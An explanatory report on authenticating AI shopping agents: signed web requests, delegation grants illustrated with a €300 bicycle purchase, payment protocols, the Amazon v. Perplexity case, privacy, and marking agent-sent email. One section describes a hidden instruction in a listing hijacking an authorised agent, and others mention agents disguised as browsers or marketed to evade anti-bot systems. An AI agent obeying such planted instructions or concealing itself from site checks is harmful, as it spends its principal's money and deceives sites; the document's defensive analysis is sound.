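OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Google's agent already sign requests, though Google signs only some of them. Google introduced the name Google-Agent on 20 March 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Google's signed requests give the address `agent.bot.goog`, and Google tells sites to keep checking names and network addresses too.

Companies that host other people's agents can sign requests on a larger scale. These companies include Browserbase and Amazon, whose Bedrock AgentCore service lets businesses run agents on Amazon's computers. Cloudflare has said that it needed to register the public keys of AgentCore's customers in bulk, and that the method doesn't identify individual users. Several of these agents may therefore visit a marketplace on behalf of hundreds of different buyers under the same signature.

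Web Bot Auth only helps agents whose operators want sites to recognise them, and some operators want to avoid recognition. For example, Staufer and colleagues report that BrowserUse's agent is marketed as able to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

A site can check signatures itself or leave that to its content delivery network, a company whose servers around the world pass the site's pages on to visitors and filter out attacks. Many large sites use one, and Cloudflare and Akamai are two of the biggest. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* documentation describes signatures as a way to verify both bots and agents. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced a separate category, "signed agents", for software that works for many end users instead of one company. According to Google, the major delivery networks, bot-detection services and web firewalls now support the protocol.

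Google suggests that if the check is too slow, a site can answer the request first, check afterwards, and penalise a fake on its next visit. That makes sense when the agent is only reading a listing, but it would be a bad way to handle a payment because the money may be gone by the time the check fails.

Most requests still carry no signature. Meunier and Major stress that a site can infer nothing from a missing signature, because the sender could be a person, an honest agent whose operator hasn't started signing requests, or an agent trying to hide.

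### The worry about gatekeepers

If a few networks check signatures for much of the web, they may also decide which agents can access sites. *Cloudflare's troubling shift from guardian to gatekeeper* (Tech Policy Press, July 2025) made this argument about the list of AI bots that Cloudflare blocks. Cloudflare can change the list on its own, and because it also sells AI services, it might be tempted to block a competitor of one of its partners. In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Nemethi (2025) accepts that signing each request is the right long-term approach, but objects that Cloudflare's version makes the company both the judge of which agents get access and the gateway they pass through.

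Engineers in the IETF working group had similar doubts. At the November 2025 meeting, Daniel Gillmor feared that the main effect would be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Others worried about the loss of anonymous browsing, and the discussion turned to such basic questions that the chairs dropped the planned technical sessions. Meunier replied that the aim was also to give bots fair access to the internet. Under its charter, the group must take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks".

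Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* notes that anyone can implement the standards without using Cloudflare, which it describes as "one option, not the whole stack". The company has also proposed registries, which are lists of the addresses where agents publish their keys. Anyone could write one, and a site could import whichever lists it trusted. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, add a file in which an agent describes its identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect from it. Like an agent card, this file is self-declared, so a registry's reliability depends on how well its author checks the agents it lists.

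The reply is right that a marketplace can fetch a key and check a signature without asking Cloudflare or anyone else. It is less convincing about who makes the decisions in practice, because sites hire these networks to avoid handling such matters themselves. In the measurements by Chen and colleagues, Cloudflare and Akamai carried 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals of AI names. The unknown bot was refused by 32% of sites behind Akamai but only 0.9% of those behind Cloudflare, so a new operator's prospects depend heavily on which network a site uses.

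It isn't clear how many site owners know about this. A site can use a public file called robots.txt to list the programs it doesn't want. When programs that load pages for AI users were refused, 88% of the refusals came from sites whose robots.txt didn't exclude them. Some owners will have chosen stricter settings in their network's control panel without updating the file, while others may have kept the default. A marketplace that wants agents as customers should ask its network provider for a list of the agents the provider turns away, and override any refusals it disagrees with.

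Being recognisable has risks even for an agent that a site admits. Chen and colleagues found a major news publisher that answered requests under every AI name with a version of its pages containing a bank's sponsored text, which ordinary browsers and Googlebot didn't receive. Such cases were rare, but a signature would make such targeting more reliable. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, worry most about sites blocking bots outright. A shopping site could block price-comparison bots, and a housing site could block a bot that monitors it for discrimination.

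One proposal uses anonymous credentials instead. An organisation called an anchor vets each operator and issues the credential. The agent proves to the site that it has a credential from that anchor, without revealing its operator. The site can still limit how many requests each agent makes, but it can't single out one operator or link its visits through the credential. It also can't audit or blocklist a particular agent. The design is at an early stage and hasn't had much security analysis.

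Anonymous credentials seem well suited to reading listings, where a marketplace mostly cares about the load on its servers. For messages and payments, the marketplace could require a named signature, since it may need to trace a bad agent to its operator. Anchors would still act as gatekeepers by deciding who gets an anonymous credential, and Rescorla and Barnes think the system would work most simply with only a few anchors.

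## Proving whom an agent acts for in a marketplace

A marketplace can use a signed web request to identify which company runs the bicycle buyer's agent, but not to confirm that the buyer agreed to spend €240. If she later tells her bank that she never approved the payment, the marketplace can show little beyond whose software placed the order.

Shops have already had trouble with an agent even though they could tell who operated it. Amazon's Buy for Me agent orders goods from other shops for Amazon's customers, using email addresses that end in @buyforme.amazon. According to thecxevolutionist's *@buyforme.amazon, Who Dis?*, a stationery supplier in Virginia began receiving dozens of orders from such an address in December 2025 for stress balls, which it had never sold. The supplier could tell that Amazon's software had placed the orders, but not what the customers had seen or agreed to.

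A delegation credential is meant to provide evidence of whom an agent acts for. It is a signed record that a particular principal allowed a particular agent to take specific actions.

### The grant for the bicycle

Suppose the woman lets her agent spend up to €300 on one marketplace until Friday, with up to €250 for the bicycle and the rest for delivery. The design here largely follows *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026), a proposal from the research labs of the consulting company Accenture. The agent carries its permission like a ticket, so the marketplace doesn't have to keep a list of permitted agents, which suits an agent that may exist for only one evening.

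The values in the table are invented. The short names in brackets are ones that existing token standards use.

| Field | Value | Why the marketplace needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant number (`jti`) | `grant-5821` | To add up spending and recognise a withdrawn grant |
| Principal (`sub`) | `customer-71` | To know whose authority the agent is using |
| Agent (`act`) | `buyer-agent-09` | To know which agent may use the grant |
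| Agent's key (`cnf`) | Fingerprint of a public key | To check that the right agent is presenting it |
| Marketplace (`aud`) | `bikes.example` | To reject grants meant for other sites |
| Purpose | One used bicycle and its delivery | To reject other purchases |
| Limit | €300 in total, including fees | To cap spending |
| Delivery address | The one saved in her account | To stop the agent sending the bicycle elsewhere |
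| Expiry (`exp`) | Friday, 23:59 | To reject late payments |
| Passing on | One further agent, with a smaller limit | To check any sub-agent |
| Her approval | Needed once unapproved payments would exceed €50 in total | To know when to ask her |
| Signature | Made with her secret key | To detect forgery and changes |

The woman registered her public key with the marketplace when she set up the agent. When the agent asks to pay €240, the marketplace makes these checks:

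1. It checks the grant's signature against her registered key. This comes first because anyone could have written the other fields.
2. It confirms that the grant is for this marketplace, that Friday hasn't passed and that she hasn't withdrawn the grant.
3. It challenges the agent to sign with the secret key that matches the grant. A thief who copied only the grant fails here.
4. It compares the item and delivery address with the grant.
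5. It adds €240 to whatever the agent has already spent or set aside. The total is within €300, so it reserves the money, and a second request arriving at the same moment can't use it.
6. It shows the woman the bicycle, the seller, the price and the address, and asks her to approve.
7. It takes the payment and issues a receipt, or releases the €240 if she declines.

Suppose the seller says somebody else has offered more, and the agent agrees to pay €310. The grant is genuine and the agent holds the right key, so the request passes the first four checks. It fails the fifth because €310 is more than €300. The marketplace takes no money. If the woman wants the bicycle at that price, she has to sign a new grant.

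The €300 limit applies to the agent's total spending, so the agent can't get around it by making two payments of €155. The signed grant doesn't record what the agent has spent, so the marketplace has to keep a running total. If the grant were valid on five marketplaces that didn't share a total, the agent could spend €300 on each, or €1,500 in all.

The seller should learn only that the payment failed. If she also learned the limit, she could ask for exactly €300 next time. Subramanian and Sengupta similarly recommend that the software guarding an agent's credentials give the same message for every refusal, so that nobody can discover its rules by trial and error.

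### A sub-agent with €50 for delivery

The agent hands the delivery to a sub-agent that specialises in couriers. The agent uses its own key to sign a second grant, which refers to `grant-5821` and lets the sub-agent spend up to €50 on delivery only, on the same marketplace, until Friday. The sub-agent may not pass this permission on. It also has to book the courier through the marketplace's checkout, because the agent has no permission to spend money elsewhere and so can't grant it. To let the sub-agent pay on a courier's own website, the woman would have to sign another grant.

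The marketplace sets the €50 aside, which leaves €250 for the bicycle. It would then refuse a bicycle at €260, even though the original limit was €300.

When the sub-agent tries to pay, it presents both grants. The marketplace checks the woman's signature on the first and the agent's signature on the second, then confirms that no field in the second allows more than the first. A courier who charges €42 passes. A courier who charges €58 doesn't, although the two purchases together would cost only

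€240 + €58 = €298.

That is within the woman's limit, but the sub-agent had authority to spend only €50. If she withdraws the first grant, the second fails too, because the marketplace checks the whole chain of grants.

Comparing amounts and dates is easy, but deciding whether "delivery" includes insurance or a crate for the bicycle is harder. Subramanian and Sengupta note that the test for whether a grant has narrowed depends on the kind of service, so the marketplace would have to publish its own definitions.

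### Tokens, credentials and payment mandates

Several formats could carry such a grant. They differ mainly in who signs it and whom the marketplace has to trust.

The most familiar way to prove whom an agent acts for is OAuth, which lets a calendar app read someone's email without learning the password. The user approves the app, and an authorisation server issues a token that the app presents to the email service. Many services then use the app's registration to identify who is acting. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that this fails when one registration covers many agents. The draft gives the user, the agent and the registered app separate fields. When agents delegate to other agents, the current agent's field also records the earlier agents in the chain.

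In McGuinness's example, Alice's agent books a business trip, and the request passes from her employer's identity system to a booking company and then to a program inside that company. Alice remains the principal throughout, though the named actor can change. Each organisation issues a new token under its own control, so the last organisation has to trust the latest issuer's record of the earlier steps. A companion draft by McGuinness would add a signed record of each step. The profile shows who is acting for whom but leaves each service to decide what that agent may do, so the €300 limit would still need its own field or rule.

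OAuth is in everyday use, and the field that names an actor comes from an existing standard. The additions for agents are mostly drafts. The IETF draft *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, now expired, would have the user consent to a specific agent, which would then authenticate itself. Liu and Xue's *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026) combines evidence of the user's consent with delegation over several steps. According to the April 2026 survey *AI Identity*, OAuth handles a single step of delegation well but not chains. Practice is further behind, and the survey cites a finding that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys, which work for whoever holds them, while only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities.

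*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same login systems. Its design links one token for the user, one for the agent and one for what the user has delegated. South and colleagues also propose turning instructions in ordinary language into access rules that a computer can enforce. The woman could say "spend no more than €300 on a bicycle", but she should check the resulting rule before signing it. According to *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025), South and colleagues also consider using verifiable credentials, alone or with a login system.

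A verifiable credential follows a standard format, and its holder stores it and shows it to services that need it. It often goes with a decentralised identifier, which the holder creates without a central authority. A public document lists the identifier's keys. The woman's bank could issue a credential allowing her agent to spend €300, and a marketplace that trusted the bank could check the signature without contacting it, though it might still have to ask whether the credential was valid.

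Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues built a prototype with four agents in two separate domains. The agents obtained credentials within their own domain and used them to authenticate to agents in the other. Their public keys were stored on a test ledger, a shared database, run by the Province of British Columbia. Language models ran the security procedure from written instructions, partly because they can interpret claims in ordinary language. The prototype worked, but the researchers found limitations when a model alone controlled the procedure. Ordinary software should make the checks for a payment, because comparing €310 with €300 doesn't require a language model, and a hidden instruction could make a model skip the comparison.

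Payment mandates, which are signed records of what a customer has agreed to buy or pay for, are narrower. In the original version of AP2, which Google published in September 2025, a customer who is present signs a basket of goods that the merchant has already signed. A customer who will be away signs her conditions in advance, much as the bicycle buyer does. A separate mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent took part.

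Visa and Mastercard approach the problem through card payments. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses signed web requests, as Web Bot Auth does, so that a merchant can recognise agents Visa has approved. The request can also carry details that help the merchant recognise the customer. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token tied to an agent, so the bank can see that an agent is paying and apply the limits the customer set.

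| Route | Who vouches for the agent's authority | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token naming user and agent | Authorisation server | OAuth is in everyday use; the agent profiles are drafts |
| Authenticated delegation | The user, through a login provider | Research proposal |
| Verifiable credential with decentralised identifier | Any issuer the marketplace trusts | Published web standards; prototype for agents |
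| AP2 | The customer, with the merchant confirming the basket | Published protocol that payment companies can build on |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa approves the agent; the agent signs | Launched in October 2025 |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | The card network and the customer's bank | Launched in April 2025; began opening to US cardholders that autumn |

A marketplace may need more than one of these. A card token can stop the agent from overspending, but it doesn't control which of the woman's old messages the agent can read. An OAuth token can control that access. The card schemes are the furthest along commercially, and a marketplace that already accepts cards has the least to build if it starts with them.

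### An agent inside the customer's browser

Marketplaces often receive no grant because the agent works in its principal's browser. When a customer logs in, the marketplace gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each request to keep her logged in. If an agent controls the browser, its requests carry the same cookie. They also come from her usual laptop and home connection, so the marketplace can't tell the agent's orders from hers.

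The cookie also gives the agent access to the rest of her account. It doesn't include her €300 limit, and the agent could change the delivery address, read years of old orders or use any saved card. The woman may have told the agent about her limits, but the marketplace can't enforce them because it never received them.

A marketplace could solve this by offering a separate login for agents. The woman would set a limit and a date, and give the agent a session restricted to those terms. But she can't create one without the marketplace's help, and some shops don't want other companies' agents at all.

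### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of having "persistently refused to operate transparently". According to Search Engine Journal, Amazon wanted Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as the Chrome browser and to identify its agents. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

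Amazon argues that a company whose software buys from another business should operate openly and accept that business's decision whether to take part. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which have the same obligation to restaurants. It also says agents put customers' data at risk and bypass its personalised pages, so customers see products chosen without regard to their history.

Perplexity replies that Comet acts for customers who have let it into their own accounts, and therefore has the same permissions they do. In court it compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card number at checkout. Amazon answered that a browser normally just displays pages, whereas Perplexity had described the assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper.

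In the case, Amazon demands that Comet identify itself and that it leave. Comet would be much easier to block if it identified itself, so Perplexity has little reason to label it for Amazon. Amazon reasonably argues that a shop can't manage agents it can't identify, but its own agent, Buy for Me, sets a poor example of asking permission. According to thecxevolutionist's newsletter, a company called Mochi Kids discovered that 4,000 of its products were on Amazon through Buy for Me, and a wholesale partner whose contract bans Amazon sales then asked why Mochi Kids was breaking the agreement.

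On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet browser out of Amazon accounts while Amazon's case against it continued. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that she found "strong evidence" that Comet had entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's authorisation. An appeals panel suspended her order about a week later.

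On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. Rijo (2026) explains the court's reasoning in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The federal law applies to a person who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the court held that the assistant is a tool, not a person. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send instructions but never contact Amazon's servers, so the customer is the one accessing Amazon's computers. The Californian claim failed for the same reason. The judges were also concerned that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for using an agent, according to McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

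Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so the August ruling stands.

That ruling doesn't decide whether a shopping agent must identify itself. The court limited it to the meaning of "access" and the facts before it, so Rijo's summary that no statute lets retailers bar agent traffic goes too far. A court might treat an agent that runs on its operator's servers differently, because the operator's own computers would contact the shop, which Perplexity's did not. The court noted in a footnote that Amazon could still "regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms of service".

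Amazon has since turned to those terms. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). If Amazon proves the accusation, it could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depends on how Comet works. On the evening of 20 September, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate the conditions its customers have agreed to. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. A delegation credential would leave less to dispute, because the agent wouldn't need the customer's password.

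Relying on contracts moves the risk to customers, who accepted the conditions. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's article, worries that people could incur serious liability without knowing it if more sites set up barriers like this. He also asks why the law shouldn't support a site that has stated its wishes so clearly, and he doesn't expect an easy answer. For the bicycle buyer, the practical risk is that the marketplace closes her account, with all its good ratings, because she lent it to an agent for one evening.

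### What delegation records reveal about the buyer

An agent that proves its authority may reveal more about its principal than an ordinary order would. When a woman's agent buys a bicycle for €240, the marketplace learns the item and price from the order. It also learns from the grant authorizing the agent that she would have paid more, wants the bicycle by Friday and leaves delivery arrangements to software.

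Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives a more serious example, in which a woman tells an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. Several airlines may know that somebody visited their websites, but knowing her instructions would tell them much more about her. Flanagan is especially concerned that different services could use agents' identifiers to connect one person's activities. If a marketplace, a pharmacy and a housing website all receive the name `customer-71`, any two of them can compare records, and a data broker could combine all three.

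One reply is selective disclosure, showing only the parts of a credential that a service needs. A courier needs to know that someone will pay for the collection, but not the price of the bicycle or the €300 limit. A draft on the IETF's OAuth system describes versions in which the recipient sees the whole chain of agents, part of it or only the current agent, with or without signed proof of each step. More simply, the marketplace can check both grants itself and send the courier only a paid booking.

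But the agent can't hide what the service must check. The marketplace needs the limit to enforce it and the grant number to keep a running total, so it can link every payment under that grant. Using a new grant for each purchase would reduce this linking. The signature can also let services link the woman's activity. If an agent shows two services the same signed credential, both may receive the same string of characters, which they can match even if every name is hidden. Subramanian and Sengupta recommend BBS signatures, which let the holder produce a different proof each time.

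Another reply is to use a separate identifier for each service. The woman's login provider could call her `customer-71` at the marketplace and `customer-k4` at the pharmacy. Each service could still recognise her when she returned, and ban her if she cheated, but they couldn't match the two names. Her agent would also need a different name and public key at each service, since a key that only she uses would identify her at both.

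Separate identifiers work much better for reading or buying something digital than for buying a bicycle. The marketplace and the courier both need an address and probably a phone number, and she may use the same card everywhere. Even without those details, a bicycle sold at 19:02 would be easy to connect with a bicycle collection booked on the same street at 19:05. The login provider can also link all the names it has created, and the agent's operator may see the whole task. If the marketplace has to ask someone whether a grant is still valid, whoever answers learns where she is shopping.

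So both techniques are worth using, but only against tracking that depends on the delegation record. A simpler protection is to leave reasons out of the grant. "Deliver before 17:00" is enough for a courier, who doesn't need to know that the woman has a hospital appointment at six. The bicycle seller only needs the marketplace to confirm that a customer has approved the purchase and paid.

### When an authorised agent is hijacked

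A hidden instruction in a bicycle listing can take over a properly authorized agent. The marketplace's early checks still succeed because the grant is genuine and hasn't expired, and the agent has its key.

Subramanian and Sengupta propose keeping the agent's secret keys in a separate secure program that the language model can't read, so an instruction in a listing can't make the model reveal them. This stops a thief from using the agent's credentials elsewhere, but a hijacked agent can still get the secure program to sign a purchase that the grant allows. They argue from the design that it protects against hijacking, and they don't report measurements of that protection.

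The spending limit caps how much money a hijacking can lose. If the hidden instruction is to pay €240 twice, the marketplace refuses the second payment because the €480 total would exceed the limit. The limit doesn't help if the instruction is to buy a nonexistent bicycle that a swindler has listed for €250. Spending limits also don't protect information. The agent could still send the seller the woman's address or tell him the most she would pay, so the grant should restrict what the agent can read as well as what it can buy.

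Fresh confirmation from the woman can catch the €250 swindle if she sees the real details, so the marketplace or her bank should display them. If the agent writes the message, a hijacked agent can describe the bicycle she wants and attach her approval to a different one. She should approve the purchase by signing the seller, item, price and address together, so that the agent can't reuse her approval for another purchase.

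Subramanian and Sengupta's example separates permission to reserve from permission to pay. A traveller gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000 for a trip to Paris, and that agent gives a flight agent a budget of $1,500 but permission only to reserve seats. Once the traveller has approved the whole plan, the coordinating agent withdraws the first grants and issues new ones that allow payment and set more precise amounts. The bicycle agent could likewise reserve the bicycle, and the woman would then authorise a payment of exactly €240 to that seller.

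If she had to approve every small payment, she would probably stop reading the requests. The grant therefore lets the agent spend a total of €50 without approval. If the €50 limit applied to each payment instead, the agent could spend the whole €300 without asking her once. With the total limit, a hijacked agent can spend at most €50 before the marketplace asks her, and it can reach €300 only if she approves something she shouldn't.

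After the payment, the woman, the seller and the marketplace each need a signed receipt with the grant number, the agent, the item, the price, the time and her approval. If she says she never agreed, the seller can point to the approval. If the receipt shows €310 under a €300 grant, the marketplace failed to check the price against the limit. It is less clear who should bear the loss when everyone made the right checks and the agent was hijacked anyway. *AI Identity* found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents, so a bank or court would have to work from the evidence. The marketplace should therefore keep a copy of the listing as the agent read it, because a swindler can delete the hidden instruction as soon as the money arrives.

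## Marking email that an agent wrote or sent

After paying for the bicycle, the agent emails a courier about collecting it. The courier receives a message that appears to come from a customer, with no grant to check and no marketplace to label it. There is no agreed standard for showing that an agent wrote or sent an email. Mail servers check where messages come from, but those checks are meant to catch forged addresses, and an agent that uses its principal's own mailbox isn't forging an address.

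### SPF, DKIM and DMARC

Anyone can put any address in the From line of an email, just as anyone can write any return address on an envelope. Receiving servers therefore make three checks, using records that the owner of each domain (the part of an address after the @) publishes in the internet's directory of names. Suppose the courier's server receives an email from `buyer@mail.example`:

1. For SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the server looks at which machine delivered the message and at the return address for failed deliveries, which readers rarely see. If the domain in that return address lists the machine as a permitted sender, SPF passes.
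2. For DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server has already signed the text and some of the header lines with its domain's secret key. The courier's server fetches the public key and checks the signature, which fails if someone has changed the collection time on the way.
3. For DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance), the server compares the domains that passed with the one in the From line. At least one has to match.

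A scammer can pass SPF and DKIM using their own domain. But if they put `buyer@mail.example` in the From line, DMARC fails because the domain that passed those checks doesn't match `mail.example`. The owner of `mail.example` can ask receiving servers to reject such messages, but each server decides whether to do so. The standard's May 2026 revision kept these rules, according to Suped's *RFC 9989 explained*.

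The table shows the courier's copy of the email in two cases, with invented names and shortened values.

| Header line | The woman types and sends it | Her agent sends it from her mailbox | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| `From` | `buyer@mail.example` | `buyer@mail.example` | The sender the courier sees |
| `Return-Path` | `buyer@mail.example` | `buyer@mail.example` | The address SPF uses |
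| `DKIM-Signature`, `d` | `mail.example` | `mail.example` | The domain that signed |
| `DKIM-Signature`, `h` | `from:to:subject:date` | `from:to:subject:date` | The header lines the signature covers |
| `DKIM-Signature`, `bh` | `Kp3v` | `x9Tw` | A fingerprint of the text |
| `Authentication-Results` | `spf=pass; dkim=pass; dmarc=pass` | `spf=pass; dkim=pass; dmarc=pass` | What the courier's server found |

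Only the fingerprint differs, and it would also differ if the woman had worded the email another way. The three passes are correct in both cases, because `mail.example` sent the message. The IETF's *DMARCbis* (2024), a draft of the current standard, explains that a pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain, and doesn't indicate the value of the message or the owner. A pass doesn't identify the woman either, so if `mail.example` has a million customers, the courier is relying on the company to stop one of them from writing as another.

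Other header lines sometimes identify the software that sent a message, but an agent can avoid leaving even that trace. In December 2025, agents in AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, sent thank-you notes to well-known programmers. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) used the logs to reconstruct how one agent sent its message. It opened Gmail in a browser, typed the message and clicked "Send", as a person would.

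### Logos and blue checkmarks

Some mail programs use a standard called BIMI (Brand Indicators for Message Identification) to show a company's logo beside messages that pass DMARC. Gmail, among others, requires a mark certificate, which a certificate company issues after checking the logo. According to *Getting started with Mark Certificates*, a guide from the issuer Sectigo, the customer must control the domain and enforce DMARC, the logo file must meet technical rules, and the organisation's details must match its trademark or its evidence of having used the logo before.

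A company with a registered trademark can get a Verified Mark Certificate. A company without one can get a Common Mark Certificate if it can document 12 months' use of its logo. Only the Verified Mark Certificate earns Gmail's blue checkmark, according to *Brand Trust, Mark Certificates*, a guide from the issuer SSL.com. When Gmail introduced the checkmark in May 2023, hovering over it showed a note that the sender had verified its ownership of the domain and the logo (Fortune, 2023).

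Within weeks, the security architect Chris Plummer found the checkmark and the UPS logo on a fraudulent email. Google at first marked his report as "intended behavior", then reversed itself, according to 9to5Google. The email security company Valimail traced the problem to SPF. The message had reached Gmail through a large provider that also hosts UPS's mail, so DMARC passed because UPS permitted the sending server. Google told The Register that it would now require DKIM for the checkmark. This is an improvement because a DKIM signature requires the domain's secret key, while many unrelated customers may share a provider's servers.

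Even a genuine checkmark doesn't show the courier whether an agent wrote or sent the email, because a company's agent gets the same checkmark as its staff. The bicycle buyer can't get a checkmark because she has no trademark. But if her agent writes from its operator's domain, the courier may see the operator's logo and checkmark on a request that nobody has confirmed with her.

### The header for automatic mail

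Email has had a mark for automation since long before AI agents. Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, defined a header line called Auto-Submitted with three standard values:

- `auto-generated`, for a message that software sends on its own initiative;
- `auto-replied`, for an automatic answer to another message;
- `no`, for a message from a human, which senders can normally leave out.

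The main purpose of the `Auto-Submitted` header field was to stop email loops. Two people's automatic holiday replies can keep answering each other until somebody intervenes, so Moore tells automatic responders not to answer any message in which the field has a value other than `no`. Agents could revive the problem because they can generate a reply to any message. If a buyer's agent and a courier's agent keep thanking each other, and each takes 30 seconds to reply, they will exchange 1,440 emails in 12 hours.

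Most readers never see the header because mail programs normally show only the sender, recipients, subject and date. Moore suggests starting the subject with "Auto:" so that people can recognize automated messages, but software shouldn't treat the prefix as proof that a message is automated.

For the courier email, `auto-generated` is the accurate value. But if the courier takes bookings through an automatic system that follows Moore's advice, the system won't answer an email marked that way, so the agent would have to leave out the header to get its booking. The advice made sense when an automatic sender could rarely do anything useful with a reply. A courier that wants agents as customers should make an exception for first requests while still limiting the number of replies in a thread.

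### Current proposals and providers' rules

Auto-Submitted also doesn't identify who is responsible for the software. According to Fast Company, the researcher Henry Shevlin received an email from an agent that identified itself as a language model, but the student who had built it took most of a month to come forward. Knowing that the sender was automated didn't tell Shevlin whom to contact if he had wanted the messages to stop.

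*Agent Attribution Header Fields* (Chuang and Gustafsson, 2026), a draft written at Google, adds a header line called Agent-of that gives the email addresses of the humans responsible for the agent. A second line, Agent-attribution, can describe more complicated arrangements in a form meant only for machines. If one agent creates another, the responsible person's address should pass to the new agent. Receiving servers must ignore both lines unless a valid DKIM signature covers them, and the person's domain must match the signing domain.

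That last rule prevents a swindler from naming a stranger as responsible, but it suits companies better than private buyers. Suppose the bicycle agent writes from its operator's domain, `agent.example`, and names `buyer@mail.example` as responsible. The domains don't match, so the courier's server must disregard her address unless `mail.example` also signs the message. If the agent uses her own mailbox, the domains match, but they would also match if another customer of `mail.example` named her, so her mail provider would have to prevent that. Chuang and Gustafsson warn that the lines are only claims by the sender and imply no trustworthiness. Their draft is experimental, is outside the IETF's standards process, and expires on 21 December 2026 unless they renew it.

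Google already marks some agents' actions in its office software. In August 2026, it let flows, the automations that employees build in Workspace Studio, send email as well as draft it, according to Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026). By default, recipients inside and outside the company see the flow's name, its owner's name and a badge. If an administrator turns this off, the action appears under the owner's name. The feature is in beta and covers only newly created flows in some of Google's apps. Studio isn't sold for personal accounts.

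Microsoft describes two arrangements in its business software, one in which an agent has "send-as" permission on an existing mailbox and one in which it has its own identity and email address. The second would give recipients something to recognise, but it was still in preview when Agent 365 launched in May, according to 365 Community's *Microsoft Agent 365 FAQ*. Microsoft advises administrators to restrict whom an agent can email and who can find it in the company's address list. Those settings protect the company but don't add a mark that outside recipients would see.

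### Four ways to mark the courier email

Which marks survive forwarding depends on how the message is forwarded. The courier's office may automatically relay its mail to a dispatcher's account. The message then arrives from the office's server, so SPF usually fails, but DKIM still passes if the relay changes nothing that the signature covers. Mailing lists often change signed content, for example by adding a footer, which makes DKIM fail. When a person presses "Forward", the mail program writes a new email that quotes the old one. The original headers are normally gone, and any checks apply to the person who forwarded it.

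| Mark | After automatic relaying | After someone presses "Forward" | What a recipient can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate address or subdomain | Stays | Often stays as quoted text, with no proof | That the domain sent the message |
| Machine-readable header | Usually stays | Lost | With DKIM, that the sending domain included it |
| Visible line in the text | Stays | Stays unless someone deletes it | With DKIM, that nobody changed it on the way |
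| Signed credential | Stays if nothing strips it | Lost from a header; may survive as an attachment or link | The issuer's claim, if the recipient has suitable software and trusts the issuer |

A separate address for agents suits an organisation. A bicycle shop could have its agents send mail from `agents.shop.example`, so that couriers could filter those messages and the shop could shut the agents off without affecting its staff's accounts. An individual customer can't create a subdomain of her mail provider. She might be able to use `buyer+agent@mail.example`, but Levine (2025), in *Structured Email and AI Agents*, points out that the plus sign is only a common convention and that each mailbox owner decides what it means, so a courier can't infer from it that an agent is writing.

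The sender's name should also identify the agent's operator or principal, since the maker of the model usually can't answer for the message. AI Village's agents wrote from their own domain, and the note to one of the programmers, Rob Pike, ended with a notice that he was dealing with an AI system. But the sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw people blaming Anthropic, which makes that model but had no part in the experiment.

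A new domain may also have trouble getting mail delivered. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, by the security writer Schneier, includes a message whose sender said it was an agent running its own mail server. Other servers had accepted six of its seven emails, and one had refused because the sender's network address had no matching name on record. The sender complained that there was "no channel for a bot that wants to be labelled". The complaint is fair, though nobody has confirmed that software wrote the message unaided.

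Signed credentials could convey the most, including that the woman authorised this booking. The signature would need to cover the email's text and the courier's address, or someone could copy the credential onto another email. So far, only competing designs exist. *Hardware Email Attestation* (Drake, 2026) ties a sender's identity to a security chip and gives software-only agents a lower level of trust. *Signed Email Authentication Layer (SEAL)* (Ahearn, 2026) proposes a signed header meant to survive relaying. Both drafts are individual proposals, and those versions expired in October. MultiMail already sells something similar. Its *Machine-Readable AI Disclosure for Every Email Your Agent Sends* describes a header that recipients check against the company's public key, but a courier that has never heard of MultiMail won't look for it.

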